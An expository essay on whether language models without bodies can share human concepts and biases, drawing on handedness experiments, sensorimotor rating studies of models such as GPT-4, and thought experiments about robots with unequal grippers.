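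In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) deliberately defends what she considers the minority view, that a model trained only on text can capture the essential parts of meaning. According to one theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought. People understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", for example, although they cannot point to that baby. According to another theory, a word refers to something through a chain of speakers that leads back to it. Pavlick's readers can talk about her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, without having met her, because they learned the name from someone who had. A model trained on what people wrote is at the end of a similar chain. Harnad could reply that her readers have at least met other grandmothers. Pavlick concludes only that informed people disagree about how much meaning depends on grounding, so a model's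 lack of grounding does not settle what it can represent.

A system's biases could match ours or differ from them whether or not it understands any words. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, although it understands nothing about weight. GloVe, a program that represents words by the words that appear near them, linked insects with unpleasantness, and hardly anyone would say that it understood either.

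Concepts and biases can also vary independently. Someone born without a sense of smell probably has an unusual concept of a rose, but there is no obvious reason why they would be less prone to anchoring. An experiment on handedness shows that two people with the same concept of a zebra can have opposite biases about where to put one.

### How hands produce a bias

Grounded cognition, a field of psychology, studies how concepts get their meaning from experience. Its central idea is that people represent a concept by partly re-activating the states they were in when they experienced it, so understanding the word "kick" involves brain areas similar to those used in kicking. According to Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, most researchers now accept a hybrid view, in which people also use formats not tied to any sense. They warn that the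 field's two main theories became too detailed too early, which makes them hard to test.

If experience shapes concepts, people with different bodies should think differently. Casasanto tested this in *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts* (2009) by comparing right-handers with left-handers. In one task, people read about a character called Bob, who loved zebras and hated pandas, or the reverse. There was a box on either side of Bob, and they had to put the animal he loved in the box that best represented good things and the animal he hated in the other. Right-handers tended to put the animal he loved on the right, and left-handers on the left.

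The proposed cause is fluency, or ease of action. People handle things more easily on the side of their better hand, and they tend to like what they can do easily. Over a lifetime, they come to associate that side with good experiences and the other with clumsiness. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* mentions a similar effect in expert typists, who prefer pairs of letters that are easy to type. A language model doesn't type with fingers, so it has no such reason to prefer one pair of letters.

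*Specific to Whose Body?* describes experiments in which the association also affected how people chose between two products, two job applicants or two alien creatures shown side by side. Right-handers tended to prefer the one on the right and left-handers the one on the left, even when they answered aloud. If the side is irrelevant to an applicant's merits, this preference is a cognitive bias by almost any norm.

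Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries.

| | Good animal on the left | Good animal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 154 left-handers | 58% | 42% |
| 2,068 right-handers | 39% | 61% |

The researchers describe right-handers as roughly twice as likely as left-handers to put the good animal on the right. That is true of the odds (the ratio is 2.18), but the share of right-handers who did so was only about one and a half times the share of left-handers. The pattern varied between countries, and in Iran 77 of 138 right-handers put the good animal on the left.

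Dapica, Santiago and Solana (2025) examined 117 studies of the association in *Does Body-Specificity Stand on Solid Ground?* They estimate that 71 to 76 per cent of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly, rising to 81 to 90 per cent for the studies that test the hypothesis most severely. They found no statistical proof that researchers had left failed studies unpublished, but their test could easily have missed it. About 75 per cent of the results were significant, and the share they would expect if no failed studies had been left out ranges from 7 to 79 per cent.

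Dapica and colleagues point out that studying only right-handers proves little, because language and culture could also teach them to associate right with good. Stronger tests compare them with left-handers, or with right-handers whose better hand has been made clumsy by injury or by an experimenter. These studies suggest that the association comes from using one hand more easily than the other. Other studies they cite found that watching or even imagining one hand being clumsier was enough to produce it. Everyone in those studies had hands, so it remains open whether a system without them could acquire the association from descriptions of clumsiness.

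### A right-handed bias without hands

A language model can learn the right-handed majority's association of right with good from text, without the experience behind it. *Good and Bad in the Hands of Politicians* lists English phrases such as "my right hand man" and "two left feet", and notes that the Latin words for right and left are the roots of "dexterous" (skilful) and "sinister" (evil). French and German have similar links. A model that learned from such text should therefore put the good animal on the right.

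The strength of the preference should depend on what the model imitates. If a tenth of people are left-handed, a model that copied the choices in Yamada and colleagues' experiment would put the good animal on the right 59 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.42). At a temperature of 0, the model would do so every time, which no group of people does.

But those choices partly reflect people's hands. To estimate the contribution of language and culture, suppose that they push everyone equally towards the right, while the dominant hand pushes each group equally towards its own side. Right-handers lean 10.8 percentage points towards the right, and left-handers lean 8.4 points towards the left, so the hand contributes 9.6 points and language and culture contribute 1.2. With so few left-handers, the standard error is about 2 points, so the contribution of language and culture could well be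 zero. People hear the idioms all their lives, yet their hands seem to matter far more. A model has no hands to influence its choices, so the same idioms might have a larger effect on it.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Casasanto's task on language models, so this remains a prediction. The nearest evidence is a study of ChatGPT. In the study's earlier version, *Can AI hold up fists?*, ChatGPT-4 placed the words "joy", "surprise" and "sadness" on a grid and put joy above sadness, even when the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant lower positions. People also associate up with good. The later version, *Selective reproduction of spatial–emotional mappings in large language models*, reports a less consistent left-right pattern. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that any right-handed bias in the model is weaker than its association of up with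 good.

A proper test would have to rule out other explanations for a preference for the right. The English word "right" also means "correct", so a model might choose it for reasons unrelated to space. The model might also favour whichever box the prompt mentions first. Researchers could replace the words with coordinates, vary the order, and repeat the test in languages whose word for the right-hand side has no favourable second meaning. If the model still preferred the right, it would share a human bias without having the kind of body that caused it.

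### Ratings of smells and movements

The evidence on concepts is more direct. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four 2023 models. Seven scales covered features such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the concept through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much human beings experience each concept.

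GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for whether a word is good or bad, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. The correlation for how exciting a word is was only 0.64, so the general scales did not always match people better than the sensory and motor ones. But overall, the models' ratings were most similar to people's on the general scales, less similar for the senses, and least similar for movement. Google's models may not have been worse on movement than on the senses, because they did about equally badly on both when Xu and colleagues compared which words the ratings grouped together.

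People also disagree with one another, so the researchers compared the models' agreement with individuals to the agreement between two individuals. The table gives the average gap for each type of scale, in standard deviations. A negative number means a model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
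| Senses | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Movement | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

By this measure, three of the models were further from people on the senses than on movement. Their raw similarity may have been lowest for movement partly because people agree less about it. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) asked people to rate words in sentences. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions.

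GPT-4's gap was small for both the senses and movement, but it is a modest standard to agree with individuals as well as they agree with each other. Suppose that half the variance in each person's ratings comes from shared opinion and half from personal variation. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.5, while the shared opinion correlates with each person's ratings at 0.71. A model that reaches 0.5 is as good a guide to human opinion as one person, but a much worse guide than the average of many people's ratings.

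Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weakness on movement. People may write about movements less often, a form of reporting bias, or representing movement may depend more on having moved. More or better text could correct the first problem but perhaps not the second.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned only from text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and the companies did not publish enough detail to isolate the effect of the images.

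The ability to handle images does not always make a model more like people. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) tested the spatial intuitions behind words and phrases. The largest language models' intuitions correlated moderately to strongly with people's, while models that also handled images had the lowest correlations.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that language alone gives a poor account of concepts closely tied to the body. They ask whether every sense matters equally, since vision may contribute a great deal and taste and smell very little. They also question how separable language is from the senses, because it already contains so much sensory experience.

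### What comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested what models produce without a rating scale that specifies which feature to consider. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. An automatic grader sorted the answers into senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and word associations. The researchers then checked whether people and models used each category for the same nouns.

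| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers, 293 nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Free answers, second set of 236 words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Direct ratings of 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns. Larger models gave more human-like ratings but did not reliably give more human-like free answers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the gap was not limited to old systems. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

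The human ceiling estimates how well the average answers of two groups of people would agree. Averaging removes personal quirks, which makes the contrast with the models look larger than a comparison between individuals would. One person who answered ten times, as each model did, would probably fall well below 0.97. The first set of human answers also came from a German study, while the models received English translations. Neither the averaging nor the translation explains why the models agreed so much more with each other than with people.

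Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the bodily and emotional side of a concept when asked about it, but do not draw on it as people do. This difference could affect judgements. If "punishment" makes one adviser think of fear and shame and another think of "law" and "sentence", they may weigh different considerations when assessing a new prison policy, although both could describe the fear if asked. The experiments did not test such judgements, so an effect on biases is still a hypothesis.

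### Learning about the senses from words

The best evidence that language can replace some experience comes from people born blind. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people who had very little or no sight from birth thought about colours much as sighted people do. Pavlick describes evidence that children born blind develop language largely in line with sighted children. Like a language model, blind children learn from people who can see.

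But a blind child still has hands, ears, hunger and a family to talk to. The child can taste that a lemon is sour and then be told that it is yellow. These findings show that language can make up for one missing sense, but they don't show that it can make up for all of them at once.

Studies of language models suggest that text preserves much of the structure of sensory experience. Pavlick and a colleague gave models the codes and names of some colours to see whether they could name others. Pavlick compares this to being lost in the woods and working out south and west after learning where north and east are. After seeing the main colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models could infer the names of distant colours such as navy much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Trott and Bergen also cite work by Marjieh and colleagues, among others, as evidence that models trained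 only on text know a surprising amount about the physical world, but they add that such models typically do worse than people on the same tasks.

A model's answers can also become much more human-like without a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how much they experience things through each sense and through movement. They then compared which concepts people rated similarly to each other, such as pasta and noodles, with which ones the model did.

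| Training | Similarity to people on English words |
|---|---|
| None | 0.192 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 |
| English ratings | 0.724 |

Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also made the model's movement ratings more similar to people's, raising the similarity from 0.105 to 0.345, so the model must have learned more than a list of answers. However, training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved its ratings, so what it learned depended heavily on the form of the task.

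The improvement shows that the original gap was a causal constraint, at least for ratings. Bodies may still matter, because the people who supplied the ratings had them. Engineers could use the same method to teach a model the sensory ratings of an imaginary creature that tastes with its feet. Without those ratings, the model would have to work out the creature's experience from descriptions.

### Senses, limbs and needs

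Senses and limbs affect what data a learner receives, while hunger, pain and the risk of death affect its objective. A machine can have either set of features without the other. For example, a robot can have excellent cameras but no needs, and a program in a simulated world can have a need without a physical body.

This distinction suggests which biases depend on which part of having a body. Good evidence supports the effect of handedness in people, but the other entries in the table are hypotheses.

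| Human tendency | What it may depend on | What could produce it in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring things on one side | Hands of unequal skill | Arms of unequal skill, and a preference for easy actions |
| Buying too much food when hungry | A need that rises and falls | A changing need, and a habit of judging later needs by the present one |
| Avoiding something after one painful experience | Pain | A large penalty, and little later exploration |
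| Refusing a good bet that risks ruin | Starvation or death | A loss that ends all future rewards |
| Stopping too close to an anchor | Limited time and computation | The same limits, with or without a body |

A need does not have to produce a bias. Suppose a robot with a nearly empty battery has to decide how many spare batteries to order for next month. It would be right to value a charger highly now. It would make the hungry shopper's mistake only if it also used its present charge to predict how many batteries it will need next month. A program can avoid this mistake by keeping the two calculations separate.

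How much a system loses by dying also depends on whether anyone can restore it. Suppose a short cut across a damaged bridge saves 10 units of effort but carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction. An animal whose future is worth 5,000 units loses 50 on average by crossing, so it should take the long way. A robot with a recent backup would lose only its hardware, worth perhaps 200 units, so its average loss is 2 and it should cross. The two should choose differently even if the robot's body were an exact copy of the animal's.

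Needs may also influence thought through feelings. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines whether language models have functional valence, meaning states that function like good and bad feelings, whether or not the models are conscious. Such states motivate people and animals to seek more or less of something, and bias their thinking in characteristic ways. The paper concludes that current evidence does not establish functional valence in language models. It also notes that nobody has tested whether the candidate states bias models' thinking as feelings bias ours. Until someone does, a model's cautious or gloomy answers are weak evidence of anything like fear or sadness, since the model could have learned them from text.

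### Would a robot become more human-like?

Xu and colleagues hope that adding sensors and robotics to language models will help them represent concepts with something like the richness of human thought. The evidence on images gives this some support. But photographs are a favourable case, because people design cameras to record roughly what human eyes see and choose what to photograph.

Left-handers and right-handers have nearly identical bodies, live in the same places and speak the same languages, yet the difference in which hand is more skilled is enough to reverse one of their biases. If different bodies produce different minds, as this work on handedness suggests, a robot with a body unlike ours should acquire associations unlike ours.

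Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each object it picks up. Its left gripper succeeds 95 per cent of the time and its right gripper 80 per cent. It will learn to value an object on its left at 0.95 and one on its right at 0.80, which is correct for objects it has to pick up. But if it used the same values to compare two job applicants on a screen, it would be biased towards the one on the left. Swapping the grippers and letting the robot learn again should reverse this preference. A robot with eight identical arms around a central camera would have no better side, so its body would not give it this bias.

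Size could matter in a similar way. A person treats a chair as a seat, but a robot ten centimetres tall would have more reason to treat it as a roof. A robot that navigated by sonar would have no use for colour but might notice differences between materials that look the same to us. More experience with such a body could make the robot's concepts less like ours.

Some features of the world would still lead robots to form human associations. Friedrich and colleagues distinguish the body's influence on concepts from the influence of regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. A walking robot that cannot work after a fall could learn to associate being upright with success, but an underwater robot that floats equally well in any position would have no such basis for the association. So a machine could share an association with us because it faces the same physical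 problem, even if its body looks nothing like ours.

Robots may also begin with human associations if their control programs build on models that learned from text. If a robot's left gripper were its better one, it might have learned from text to favour the right, even though its body would lead it to favour the left. In people, handedness seems to affect this preference more than idioms do, but people start using their hands before they can talk. A robot that reads billions of sentences before it moves might keep the association it learned first.

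An experiment could separate the influence of the body from that of text. Researchers would train some robots from random parameters and others from a language model, and give half of each group a better left gripper and half a better right one. Each robot would then choose between pictures shown side by side. If only the body mattered, robots in both groups would prefer the side of their better gripper. If text mattered more, the robots that started from a language model would prefer the right whichever gripper was better. A robot trained from random parameters that preferred the left would have acquired a bias that most people lack, in the same way a left-handed person does.
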